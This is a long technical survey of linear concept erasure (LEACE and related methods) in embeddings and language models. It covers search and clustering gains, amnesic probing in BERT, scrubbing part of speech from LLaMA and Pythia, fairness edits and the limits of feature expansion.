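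Fan and colleagues tested this on ten embedding models. For clustering, they pooled newspaper articles, summaries of congressional bills and executive orders, each labeled with one of the same 21 policy topics. They erased the source with LEACE, grouped the vectors into 21 clusters, and measured purity, the share of documents that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. For search, they used pairs of documents about the same event or court case from different sources or in different languages. They measured recall at 1, the share of documents whose nearest neighbor was their counterpart.

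| Test | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, all three sources | GIST-small | 0.330 | 0.483 |
| Clustering, all three sources | E5-large | 0.211 | 0.297 |
| US court cases, LexisNexis and Wikipedia | E5-small | 0.176 | 0.353 |
| News, English and other languages | Nomic-v2 | 0.637 | 0.651 |
| Swiss court cases, German and French | E5-base | 0.178 | 0.748 |
| Swiss court cases, French and Italian | E5-base | 0.821 | 0.979 |
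| Swiss court cases, German and Italian | MiniLM | 0.003 | 0.023 |

Purity rose for every model with every combination of sources, and recall rose in every search setting. The gains were small where search already worked well. They were also small for models such as MiniLM that barely matched content across languages before erasure, because erasure can't add a match that isn't in the vectors.

The design favored erasure in two ways. First, Fan and colleagues fitted the eraser on the same documents they searched, though without using information about which ones were pairs. This is realistic for a fixed collection but not for a stream of new documents. Second, every case in the Swiss data existed in both languages, and when they broke up a pair, they dropped one version at random. Language and content were therefore almost independent, so correlation between them could cause little loss. If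 French documents had mostly been about tax and German ones about crime, erasing language would also have removed some of the difference between topics.

A check for side effects applied erasers fitted on either bills and newspapers or US court cases to 16 general tests of search and sentence similarity. Across two models, no score fell by more than 0.009, and the largest gain was 0.021. This is good evidence that the edit is safe on unrelated text, but the test is mild because each eraser deletes only one direction, and embeddings may vary little along that direction when the text doesn't mix the same two sources.

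They attribute the gains to the fact that language or source often dominates the vectors. For the German and French court cases, the first principal component, which is the direction in which the vectors vary most, separated the two languages almost perfectly. Across the search datasets, the share of variance along this component correlated at 0.79 with the percentage improvement in recall. That share is therefore a quick first check of whether gains are likely, although it doesn't show which property causes the variance.

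Deleting the first principal component is less reliable, because that component doesn't always match the unwanted concept. When Fan and colleagues tried this on the US court cases, it worked about as well as LEACE for the E5 models but left MiniLM's recall at 0.231 for LexisNexis and Wikipedia, compared with 0.313 after LEACE. It also did severe damage on the general tests of legal search, where one of MiniLM's scores fell from 0.864 to 0.012. Losing one dimension out of 384 is unlikely to do that much damage, so some other step in the baseline may be partly responsible.

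Erasure doesn't help every search problem. Fan and colleagues found no benefit from erasing the source of English news articles in a collection drawn from dozens of outlets, many with only a few articles each. They also cite earlier work in which LEACE gave mixed results for multilingual search. One possible reason for the mixed results is that standard search compares a short query with a long document, while Fan and colleagues' tests compared documents with each other.

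### Measures that need no task

Sometimes nobody knows what the vectors will be used for. Two measures compare the original and edited vectors directly.

The first measure is distortion. Belrose and colleagues plotted it against how accurately gender could be predicted from BERT representations of biographies, and LEACE was the only method that reduced this accuracy to chance with little distortion. Distortion depends on the units of the vectors, so it is easier to interpret as a share of their total variance.

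How much the vectors change can understate or overstate the damage. If a property depends on one coordinate with 0.01% of the total variance, deleting that coordinate barely moves the vectors but destroys the property. In the search example above, deleting language information removes 36% of each vector's squared length but improves search.

The second measure is the overlap of nearest neighbors. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues find the k nearest neighbors of each vector before and after the edit and compute the share that appear in both sets. If the edit replaced all n vectors with random ones, the overlap would be about k/n. They choose k = n/2, so the score runs from about 0.5 for random vectors to 1 for unchanged neighbors, and a score of 0.65 is closer to the random level than to full overlap.

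In an artificial test, the principal directions of random 100-dimensional vectors were deleted one at a time. Neighbor overlap correlated at about 0.99 with accuracy in predicting a label computed from the original vectors. The test favors the measure because the label depended on a random mixture of directions and all directions had similar variance. In real embeddings, a task may depend on a direction that barely affects which vectors are neighbors.

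Overlap does not measure whether the erasure worked. After RLACE edited GloVe, the overlap was 0.93, but a nonlinear probe still predicted gender with 95.5% accuracy. A nonlinear erasure method reduced gender accuracy to 52.6%, close to chance, with an overlap of 0.65.

A successful edit can also produce a low overlap. Suppose half of a collection is German and half French, and language dominates the embeddings so strongly that the nearest half of the collection to any document is exactly the half in its own language. After a perfect erasure, neighbors depend only on content, so about half of them are in each language. The overlap is then about 0.5, the same as for random vectors, even though all the content has survived and search has improved.

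Still, the overlap can reveal damage that a probe misses. One of the methods that Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested changed the vectors substantially, leaving an overlap of only 0.55, even though a probe could still predict gender from them with 98.1% accuracy. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human ratings of word similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.06, so the edit had removed most of the other information in the vectors without removing gender.

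## Measuring the loss inside a running network

In the previous section, classifiers and search tools used the edited vectors directly. Researchers can also put an edited vector back into the network and run the remaining layers on it, which shows how the network's output changes when a concept is removed. The result is harder to interpret than a classifier's score because dozens of frozen layers may come after the edit.

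### What happens after the edit

The models in this section are transformers, which keep a separate vector for each token (a piece of text or of an image). Each layer, or block, updates these vectors in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a small neural network called an MLP processes each vector separately. Both steps were trained on unedited vectors. LEACE's guarantee of the smallest mean squared change covers linear readouts, but these steps are nonlinear.

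Errors can accumulate if one edits every layer. Suppose each edit moves a vector by at most e, and each layer stretches the distance between two vectors by at most a factor g. After L layers, the vector is off by at most

e(1 + g + g² + … + g^(L−1)).

With 32 layers, this limit is about 10e for g = 0.9, 32e for g = 1 and 201e for g = 1.1.

A later layer can also make the concept linearly predictable again. Guardedness only prevents linear prediction, but an MLP can compute nonlinear functions of the edited vector, such as absolute values. If one of these functions still separates the classes, a linear predictor can recover the concept after the MLP.

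### Amnesic probing

Amnesic probing uses such an edit to test whether a network relies on a property. Elazar and colleagues erased a property from BERT's vectors with INLP and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. They also ran two controls. The first deleted as many random directions as INLP had removed. The second gave the true labels back to the network as extra coordinates and retrained the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers in the second control, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

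The main experiment edited BERT's last layer, just before word prediction. BERT gets 57% of words right in the masked version, where it has to guess a hidden word from its context, and 94% in the unmasked version, where it sees the word.

Erasing coarse part-of-speech tags in the masked version reduced accuracy mostly on function words. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, the predicted word changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "of" to "say".

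*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the test with three erasers. The table shows word-prediction accuracy in the unmasked version. Accuracy was 94.1% before any edit. The properties are a word's grammatical role (41 labels) and its part of speech, with either 45 fine or 12 coarse labels.

| Edit | Grammatical role | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
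|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random control for INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Random control for LEACE | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| INLP, labels given back | 87.1% | 92.2% | 96.6% |
| LEACE, labels given back | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.8% |

The choice of eraser changes the conclusion about what BERT uses. Erasing coarse part of speech lowers performance by 21 points with INLP but only 4 with LEACE. The concept that looks most important also changes, from grammatical role with INLP to fine part of speech with LEACE.

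Mean projection and LEACE should delete the same directions and differ only in their range. Removing grammatical role lowers performance by 14.6 points with mean projection and 7.3 with LEACE, so half of the drop after mean projection comes from the choice of range. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend trying mean projection first because it takes less compute. This is reasonable for testing whether a property matters at all, but LEACE gives a better estimate of how much it matters.

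For two of the three properties, random deletion did more damage than INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP's results cannot establish a causal link for those properties, but the control probably removed too much. INLP removed 779 directions for grammatical role, more than BERT's 768 dimensions, so some of them must overlap. In the masked version, 738 INLP directions lowered the rank of the vectors (the number of independent directions they occupy) by only 425. Random directions hardly ever overlap like this, so removing 779 of them would erase the vectors entirely.

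The accuracies fit this explanation. Across both papers, all three random controls with more than 768 directions gave exactly 4.67%, as expected if BERT always predicted the same word. A fair control has to lower the rank by as much as the edit does. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) does this for language models by comparing a one-direction LEACE edit with the removal of one random direction, and a 20-direction INLP edit with the removal of 20 random directions.

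### The layer with the largest effect

One can also erase a property at an earlier layer and let the rest of BERT run. *LEACE* does this for 18 part-of-speech tags, one layer at a time, with unmasked words. The LEACE method removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by guessing the most common one. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and did the most at layer 11.

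The paper concludes that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. INLP deletes almost half of the vector, so its effect could peak at layer 6 only because BERT is most sensitive to large deletions there. Elazar and colleagues' original results support this. They also used INLP, but after subtracting the damage from random deletions, they found the largest effect of coarse part of speech at layer 11. So a suitable control may remove much of the disagreement between the two erasers. But when they masked the words, the largest effects were around layer 3 and at layer 12, so the layer where the effect peaks also depends on the task.

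A peak near the end could also arise because fewer layers remain after the edit to rebuild the property, with one left after layer 11 compared with ten after layer 2.

Elazar and colleagues measured such rebuilding by erasing coarse part of speech at one layer and training new probes on all the later ones. With unmasked words, erasing it at any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points when it was erased at higher layers. With masked words, erasing it at layer 2 left later probes with 33–42% accuracy, close to the 32% achieved by always guessing the most common tag.

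The difference between the two versions may arise because an unmasked vector still identifies the word, which largely determines its part of speech, so later layers can recover the part of speech after it is removed. With a masked vector, this information has to come from context. Elazar and colleagues do not settle the cause. Either way, a small effect after an early edit doesn't show that the network doesn't use the property.

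One response is to edit several layers. In *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022) erased a translation model's distinction between two ways of translating idioms. They edited the idioms' vectors in layers 0 to 4, because higher layers could otherwise recover the distinction.

### Concept scrubbing

Concept scrubbing, which *LEACE* introduces, edits every layer:

1. Run a large sample of text up to the input of the first layer.
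2. Fit an eraser on those vectors and apply it immediately.
3. Pass the edited vectors through the layer to get the inputs of the next one.
4. Fit a new eraser on those, and continue to the last layer.

The order matters because each edit changes the vectors that reach the next layer. If an edit changes those vectors from x to x′, the next eraser's kernel must contain Cov(x′, z). An eraser fitted on the unedited network deletes Cov(x, z) instead, so part of the concept can remain.

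Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from two families of language models, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia. They used about 4 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4 million to test them, and labeled parts of speech with an automatic tagger. As a control, they deleted a random subspace of the same rank at every layer.

The table gives the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better. The last row is a baseline that predicts tokens by how common they are, regardless of context.

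| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random erasure | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

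For LLaMA 7B, LEACE raises the loss by 1.04 bits per byte, roughly halving the typical probability the model gives to each byte, and SAL raises it by 2.55 bits per byte. Random erasure has almost no effect, so Belrose and colleagues see strong evidence that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. They attribute SAL's larger effect to collateral damage and note that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the concept's importance.

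### How much of the rise is collateral damage?

SAL raises the loss of all seven models above the frequency baseline, by 0.34 bits in LLaMA 7B. A model with no information about the context could still match that baseline by always giving the same predictions, so the excess is not due to missing information. It arises because the frozen layers work poorly on vectors unlike those they were trained on.

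LEACE causes this kind of damage too. Its loss exceeds the baseline in three of the four Pythia models, by 0.91 bits in Pythia 6.9B. In the LLaMA models the loss stays below the baseline, but that doesn't rule out collateral damage.

LEACE moves the vectors as little as possible at each layer, but it doesn't minimize the damage to the final predictions, so another eraser might do less damage. The rise of 1.04 bits is therefore best read as an upper limit on the loss from hiding part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B. The rise grows with model size in the LLaMA family, reaching 1.34 bits at 30B. Larger models may use part of speech more, but they also have more layers over which errors can accumulate.

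Even the unavoidable part of the loss may not come from grammar alone. "The" is a very common determiner, so the average vector for determiners probably contains traces of the word itself. Deleting the difference between class means removes these traces too. Belrose and colleagues would like to see scrubbing tested on much narrower concepts, with checks on whether the model's behavior changes as expected.

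### Erasing the size of a galaxy

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) followed a single edit through every later layer of AION-1, a network with 12 blocks and 768-dimensional vectors. Each galaxy enters the network as 585 tokens, of which 576 encode its image and nine encode its brightness in different bands and the dust in the Milky Way. The task was to predict redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light by the expansion of the universe, which indicates the galaxy's distance.

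The concept was spatial extent, measured by how much of a galaxy's light falls outside a small central circle. Zhang and colleagues fitted LEACE on block 1's output for 54,204 galaxies, averaged over each galaxy's tokens. They then applied this one-direction edit to every token, ran the other 11 blocks unchanged, and trained new linear probes after each step. As a control, they fitted the same eraser to shuffled labels. The table shows the probes' R² on 13,551 other galaxies.

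| Probe placed after | Extent, no edit | Extent, erased | Redshift, no edit | Redshift, extent erased | Redshift, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (the edit) | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
| Block 2, attention | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
| Block 2, MLP | 0.915 | 0.910 | 0.836 | 0.817 | 0.830 |
| Block 4 | 0.928 | 0.916 | 0.866 | 0.837 | 0.857 |
| Block 8 | 0.936 | 0.916 | 0.901 | 0.857 | 0.894 |
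| End of encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

After the edit, linear probes at block 1 could not recover spatial extent at all. One attention step later, a probe recovered it almost as well as in the unedited network, with R² only 0.003 lower (95% interval 0.001 to 0.005).

Redshift followed a different course. At block 1, its R² fell by 0.105 (0.099 to 0.111). By the formula R²(1 − r²), this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36 between the linear predictions of redshift and extent. The loss shrank to 0.006 after block 2's attention step, then grew to 0.054 (0.050 to 0.058) by the end of the encoder, compared with 0.011 (0.009 to 0.012) for the control. The difference between these two final losses was 0.043 (0.040 to 0.047).

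Most of the final loss therefore arises after the original deletion. The later blocks seem to improve the redshift information less in the edited network than in the unedited one. Even if the concept can be read again at full strength, the network may not have recovered.

Extent could return if averaging over tokens hid it from the eraser. Suppose a galaxy has two tokens with values a and −a, where a measures its extent. The average is always zero, so an eraser fitted on averages has nothing to remove, but an attention step that gives the first token more weight makes the extent readable again. Zhang and colleagues point out that their guarantee covers only the averages, and that they can't tell whether the network recomputes the erased representation or forms a different one.

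The intervals come from resampling galaxies with the probes held fixed, so they leave out variation from retraining. The control also uses only one shuffling of the labels. Every figure comes from a newly trained probe, so the experiment doesn't measure how the edit changes the output of the redshift predictor the researchers had already trained.

A separate experiment shows that this predictor does use spatial extent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each image with a small, compact blob of the same brightness, the predictor's R² fell from 0.931 to 0.556, well below the 0.869 of a predictor trained without images.

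### General skills in current language models

Few of these experiments test how well a model still performs on unrelated tasks. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran such a test after editing out race and gender at every layer and token of four open language models. When they added realistic company details to hiring prompts, the models they tested favored Black over White candidates and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. The edit reduced the gaps in the open models to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1.

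The drop in scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, varied widely between models. Mistral Small 24B lost 0.1 percentage points and Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5. The Gemma-3 models lost more, with the 27B version falling by 1.1 points and the 12B version by 3.7, from 73.2% to 69.5%.

Karvonen and Marks move each vector to the midpoint between the two groups along the race and gender directions. An earlier version of their edit set the component along each direction to zero, which worked for Mistral and Gemma-2 but left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers. They suspect that Gemma-3 is sensitive because its vectors are unusually long. If the average vector has a large component along one of these directions, setting that component to zero shifts every vector by a large amount, and the frozen layers can't compensate.

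The edit did little damage, but this doesn't show how much damage full erasure would do. Karvonen and Marks divide the difference between the group means by each coordinate's standard deviation before projecting. Unless all coordinates have the same spread, this changes the direction, so the group means stay unequal after the edit and a linear probe could still detect race or gender. The edit largely achieved their goal of making hiring decisions fairer.

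A single task score can also mislead. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, removed language-specific directions from the middle layers of multilingual models and reported better reasoning. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 37 fixed versions of this method on Qwen2.5-7B, using 250 school math problems in 11 languages. Besides accuracy, they measured how often the model answered in the question's language, and how often an answer was both correct and in that language.

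| Edit | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten directions, half strength | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One direction | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The edit that gave the highest accuracy often made the model answer in another language, so the model gave fewer usable answers than it did without the edit. Changing only the prompt had a similar effect. When Punglia and colleagues left the question unchanged but translated the worked examples into Chinese, accuracy rose by 3.4 points and the share of answers in the right language fell by 95 points.

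None of this required erasing language from the vectors. In a separate test on four models, Punglia and colleagues fully projected out up to 100 directions, and newly trained probes still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. Ten directions are enough to equalize the means of 11 languages, but only on the data used to find them. Punglia and colleagues found their directions on a different set of math problems, which may explain why so much information about language remained.

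The one-direction edit gained 1.6 points on the combined measure. Only three of the 37 edits improved that measure, and Punglia and colleagues picked the best one using the same problems they scored it on, so the gain still needs confirmation on new problems.

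## Why adding features can reduce the loss

After erasure, a refitted linear readout can recover at most R²(1 − r²), whatever the range of the projection. This limit applies only to linear functions of x. Feature expansion changes the values in this limit by replacing x, before the erasure, with a longer vector that also contains nonlinear functions of x.

### Old readouts stay available

Let φ consist of the d coordinates of x followed by some new features. After an eraser removes only Cov(φ, z), a refitted readout can use any linear function of φ that is uncorrelated with z. Every linear function of x is also a linear function of φ, with zero weight on the new features. Every readout available after erasing x is therefore also available after erasing φ, so the best achievable score cannot fall. This argument requires only the zero-covariance condition from *LEACE* and holds for any training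 loss.

The score can rise only if some of the new features are not linear functions of x. Appending zeros, rotating the vector or multiplying it by a tall random matrix doesn't help, because each leaves the set of linear functions unchanged.

The eraser must also delete no more than necessary. INLP might run for more rounds on the longer vector and leave less of x than if it were run on x alone.

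### An example with one number

Suppose that y and z are independent coin flips, each 1 or −1, and that a network stores only x = y + 2z.

| y | z | x | x² | x³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | 9 | −27 |

The value of x determines both labels, but a linear readout of x explains only 20% of the variance of y. Since Cov(x, z) = 2 and x is the only coordinate, guardedness requires deleting x, after which a linear readout explains none of the variance of y.

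Adding x² = 5 + 4yz doesn't help. This feature is uncorrelated with z, so it survives the erasure, but it is also uncorrelated with y.

Adding x³ does help. Because y² = z² = 1, expanding the cube gives x³ = 13y + 14z. The concept cancels in the combination

7x − x³ = −6y,

so this combination survives the erasure, and a refitted readout recovers y exactly. It takes a cubic because y alternates between −1 and 1 as x goes from −3 to 3. A polynomial of lower degree can't change sign three times.

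In this example, adding features raised the R² of a readout before erasure from 20% to 100% and lowered the correlation r between the predictions of y and z from 1 to 0. Only the change in r concerns the damage from erasure, so a fair test compares the longer vector with and without erasure. The share lost, r², can even rise if the new features help to predict y only through z, but the score that remains after erasure can't fall.

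The expansion has to come before the erasure, because once the eraser has turned x into a constant, no function of the result can recover y.

### What no feature can recover

Adding features cannot raise R² above the earlier cap of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between y and z. The cap holds because a readout uncorrelated with z can covary only with the part of y that cannot be predicted linearly from z.

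If x determines both labels and the features can express both linearly, that part of y is a linear function of the features, and the loss is exactly ρ². In the example, if the two coins matched 80% of the time, ρ would be 0.6, and erasing z from (x, x³) would lose 36% of the variance of y.

The limit that Zhao and colleagues proved holds even with infinitely many features. They also work out how it changes if a share α of the variance of z stays predictable. It becomes

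(√((1 − ρ²)(1 − α)) + ρ√α)².

With ρ = 0.6, the limit is 64% for α = 0 but 84% for α = 0.05. A small leak can therefore look like a large reduction in the loss, and a score above 1 − ρ² is a sign that the erasure is incomplete.

Another limit doesn't depend on the task. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that an edited vector fully independent of z can carry at most H(x | z) bits of information about x, where H(x | z) is the uncertainty about x that remains once z is known. In the example, x has four equally likely values, so it carries two bits. Once z is known, one bit remains, and y is exactly that bit. Erasing z from (x, x³) therefore keeps as much information about x as full erasure allows.

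The loss can exceed ρ² if the network gives different inputs the same vector. Suppose it had stored x = y + z instead. Then (y, z) = (1, −1) and (y, z) = (−1, 1) both give x = 0, and any function of x has the same covariance with y as with z. Hiding z therefore destroys all the linear signal for y, even though y and z are independent, and no added feature can prevent this.

The opposite features A and B in Samanta and colleagues' small networks are an intermediate case. An input's position on their shared axis is the strength of B minus the strength of A. An input with only A, at 0.3, therefore lands on the same point as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, and no readout can distinguish them. Such overlaps are rare because each feature is present only 10% of the time.

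To see how much loss expansion could prevent, suppose that each feature is either absent or present at strength 1, and call the shared coordinate t. A linear readout of t explains 50% of the variance of A before B is erased and none afterwards. With |t| added as a second coordinate, a readout explains 88% after the erasure. Expansion thus reverses most of this crowding, because the sign of t nearly always shows which of the two features is present.

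An eraser can get past the ρ² limit only by giving up guardedness. One proposed eraser, TC-LEACE, equalizes the concept groups' means only within each task class. In the chest X-ray example, patients with a collapsed lung would have the same average score on any linear readout whether or not they had a tube. The same would be true among patients without a collapsed lung. A linear probe could still predict the tube, because it could predict the collapsed lung, which is correlated with the tube. Task accuracy can still fall if the directions that separate the groups within a class also help to separate the classes.

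### Expanding only inside the eraser

A running network can't use a longer vector, because its next layer takes exactly d numbers as input. Avitan and colleagues raise this problem for Obliviator, a nonlinear eraser whose output can have a different length from its input. One solution is to use the extra features only to calculate how far to move x.

When all means are zero, LEACE removes a single concept z by subtracting s·ẑ/Var(ẑ) from x, where s = Cov(x, z) and ẑ is the best linear prediction of z from x. If ẑ is instead the best linear prediction of z from the longer vector φ, the subtraction still removes all of the covariance between x and z. One can do this by fitting LEACE to φ, applying it and keeping the first d coordinates. In the example, LEACE turns (x, x³) into (y, 13y), and keeping the first coordinate leaves y.

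EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, describes two limiting cases in blog posts:

- **Free-Form LEACE** lets the eraser use any function of x. EleutherAI proves that the function closest to x with zero covariance with z is x − Cov(x, z)·(f(x) − E[z])/Var(f(x)), where f(x) = E[z | x] is the average of z among inputs with that value of x. With several concept components, the inverse of their covariance matrix replaces the division.
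- **Oracle LEACE** lets the eraser see z itself. EleutherAI shows that the closest edit is x − Cov(x, z)·(z − E[z])/Var(z), which is what remains of x after regressing it on z.

The idea behind the second edit is older. *Oblivious Data for Fairness with Kernels* (Grünewälder and Khaleghi, 2020) subtracts from x its average given the sensitive attribute z. If x is a person's height and z is gender, the result is how far the person's height is above or below the average for their gender.

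The posts describe Oracle LEACE as more surgical than the other two erasers but don't put a number on the difference. A general formula for the distortion follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Suppose that an eraser subtracts Δᵢ from coordinate i, where Δᵢ is a linear function of its features. Erasure requires Cov(Δᵢ, z) = sᵢ. If ẑ is now the best prediction of z from those features, the part of z that it misses is uncorrelated with Δᵢ, so Cov(Δᵢ, ẑ) = sᵢ too. This gives

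Var(Δᵢ) ≥ sᵢ²/Var(ẑ).

The choice Δᵢ = sᵢ·ẑ/Var(ẑ) attains this minimum in every coordinate at once, so the smallest possible distortion is |s|²/Var(ẑ). For an oracle, ẑ = z and the distortion is |s|²/Var(z). Therefore,

distortion = oracle distortion ÷ share of the variance of z that the eraser can predict.

The table applies this to x = y + 2z.

| Eraser | What it can use | Share of z predicted | Output | Distortion |
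|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Linear functions of x | 80% | 0 | 5 |
| Free-Form LEACE | Any function of x | 100% | y | 4 |
| Oracle LEACE | z itself | 100% | y | 4 |

The formula also implies that extra features help little when a linear probe already predicts the concept well. In the galaxy network from the previous section, a linear probe explained 90% of the variance in spatial extent at block 1, so even a perfect prediction of extent would reduce the distortion there by only about 10%.

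If the readout is refitted, expansion inside the eraser can't do worse than ordinary LEACE. A readout with weights perpendicular to s gives the same output before and after the edit, and these are exactly the readouts that ordinary LEACE leaves available. The new edit adds one more readout, along s. Expansion inside the eraser also can't do better than giving the readout the whole edited φ, because each output coordinate is a linear function of φ that is uncorrelated with z. The gap between these two options can be large. If the task in the example were to tell whether y and z match, x² would be enough to do it, but the one-dimensional output y would be useless.

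The edit can also make a frozen readout more accurate. The original least-squares readout of y is x/5. Its output always has the same sign as z, so it gets y right only half the time. After the edit, the same readout outputs y/5, which always has the right sign.

EleutherAI notes that the main difficulty with Free-Form LEACE is estimating f(x) in high dimensions, and suggests training a neural network on a large dataset to do it. Its demonstration uses a toy problem in which f has an exact formula.

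A network's estimate must also have the right scale. If the network doubles every deviation of the true f(x) from its mean, dividing by the variance of the outputs removes only half of the covariance with z. If the deviations are too small, the edit removes too much and reverses the sign of the covariance. Dividing instead by the covariance between the outputs and z makes the erasure exact whenever that covariance is nonzero, so a poor estimate only increases the distortion.

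### When the eraser uses the label

Oracle LEACE needs the true value of z for every input, which rules it out for most deployed systems. It can also make the concept easier for a nonlinear predictor to recover, because its output depends on z as well as x. Ordinary and Free-Form LEACE can't add information about z, since their output depends only on x.

Suppose that classes A and B are equally common and that x is either 0 or 1. It equals 1 for 50% of class A and 60% of class B, so the best guess of the class from x is right 55% of the time. Oracle LEACE moves both class means to 0.55 by adding 0.05 to every value in class A and subtracting 0.05 from every value in class B. The values become 0.05 and 1.05 in class A, and −0.05 and 0.95 in class B. A linear predictor of the class now does no better than a constant, but a lookup table identifies the class every time.

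In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that neural networks trained from scratch on data edited this way were often better at extracting the concept than networks trained on the original data. The post therefore recommends the method mainly for the internal vectors of a frozen network, which can't adapt to the traces the edit leaves.

An eraser that targets quadratic as well as linear predictors carries the same risk. According to *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025), it can add class information if it treats each class differently. The paper also offers an approximate version that applies the same transformation to every input.

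### What the longer vector still reveals

After expansion, guardedness applies to linear predictors that use the longer vector. These include more predictors than before, some of them nonlinear in x. But the longer vector can also retain more information about the concept that other nonlinear predictors can use.

If both x² and x³ are added in the example, LEACE turns (x, x², x³) into (y, 5 + 4yz, 13y). No linear predictor of z can then do better than a constant, but subtracting 5 from the second coordinate, dividing by 4 and multiplying by the first gives z exactly. Erasing z from x alone leaves only a constant, and erasing it from (x, x³) leaves only y, which is independent of z. Adding x² therefore lets a nonlinear probe recover z without improving a linear readout of y.

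Grünewälder and Khaleghi explain why guardedness in a longer vector doesn't give full independence. With a rich enough set of features, guardedness would give independence if every edited vector were still the expansion of some possible input. The edit usually moves vectors away from such expansions, and less dependence can remain when the vectors stay close to them.

Each added feature may therefore help a nonlinear probe recover the removed concept, even if it also improves performance on the task. A user who worries about this should test nonlinear probes on the longer vector after editing it, and leave out features that don't help with the task.

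### Noise, small samples and penalties

The cubic readout relies on two large terms canceling, so it is sensitive to noise. The table shows the R² for y after erasing z from (x, x³), where x = y + 2z plus Gaussian noise.

| Standard deviation of the noise | R² for y after erasure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 38% |

At a noise level of 0.3, the four values of x are still easy to tell apart. Features that indicate which of the four values is nearest would recover almost all of y. Most of the 35% loss therefore comes from using a cubic, which is steepest at the outer values and so amplifies noise most there.

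The guarantee that the score can't fall also assumes unlimited data. With Gaussian features, 2,000 training examples and no penalty, a least-squares readout of 500 features has an expected error on new data of about 1.33 times the unavoidable error. Adding another 500 useless features raises this to 2.0 times. A simple expansion can add far more than 500 features, because a 768-dimensional vector has 295,296 distinct squares and pairwise products.

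With more features, the eraser needs more data too. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions, *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* deleted one direction estimated from a sample, then tested how well new probes could predict the concept on independent data. Their AUROC was 0.881 when the eraser had 100 examples, 0.754 with 1,000 and 0.572 with 8,000. Deleting the true direction gave 0.499. Errors in the estimated direction add up over coordinates, so with the same number of examples, a representation with more features generally leaks more of the concept. Together with Zhao and colleagues' result on small leaks, this means that adding features when data is limited can appear to preserve task signal partly because it erases the concept less completely.

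A penalty on large weights also complicates the comparison, because its effect depends on the units of the features. In the example, x³ has 73 times the variance of x, so the penalty favors readouts that rely on x³. Scaling all features to the same variance removes this preference, and retuning the penalty for the longer vector makes the comparison fairer.

Before expanding the representation, one can repeat the two regressions for R² and r on the longer vector, using held-out data. If R²(1 − r²) doesn't rise, the new features are unlikely to help a linear readout.

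### Earlier versions and their results

Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019) made the closest earlier proposal in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*. They expand a fixed representation with a kernel (a way to use a very large set of nonlinear features without listing them), then compress the result into a short vector. They choose the compression so that a linear readout can predict the task label from this vector but a linear adversary can't predict the concept. A weight sets the balance between the two goals, and the best solution has an exact formula.

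The first test used three-dimensional points from four clusters, each with its own combination of color and shape. The aim was to hide color and keep shape. After training on 4,000 points, the nonlinear version reduced accuracy at predicting color to 50%, the chance level, on 1,000 other points. It also kept accuracy at predicting shape higher than the linear version did.

Adding features made no difference on two real datasets. With both versions, hiding gender in US census records lowered accuracy at predicting income from 85.0% to 84.1%, and hiding age in German credit records lowered accuracy at predicting credit risk from 80.0% to 76.3%. The census loss was less than a percentage point, so that result is weak evidence about cases where the loss is large. The credit loss was larger, but that dataset has only 1,000 records, which may be too few to learn useful nonlinear features.

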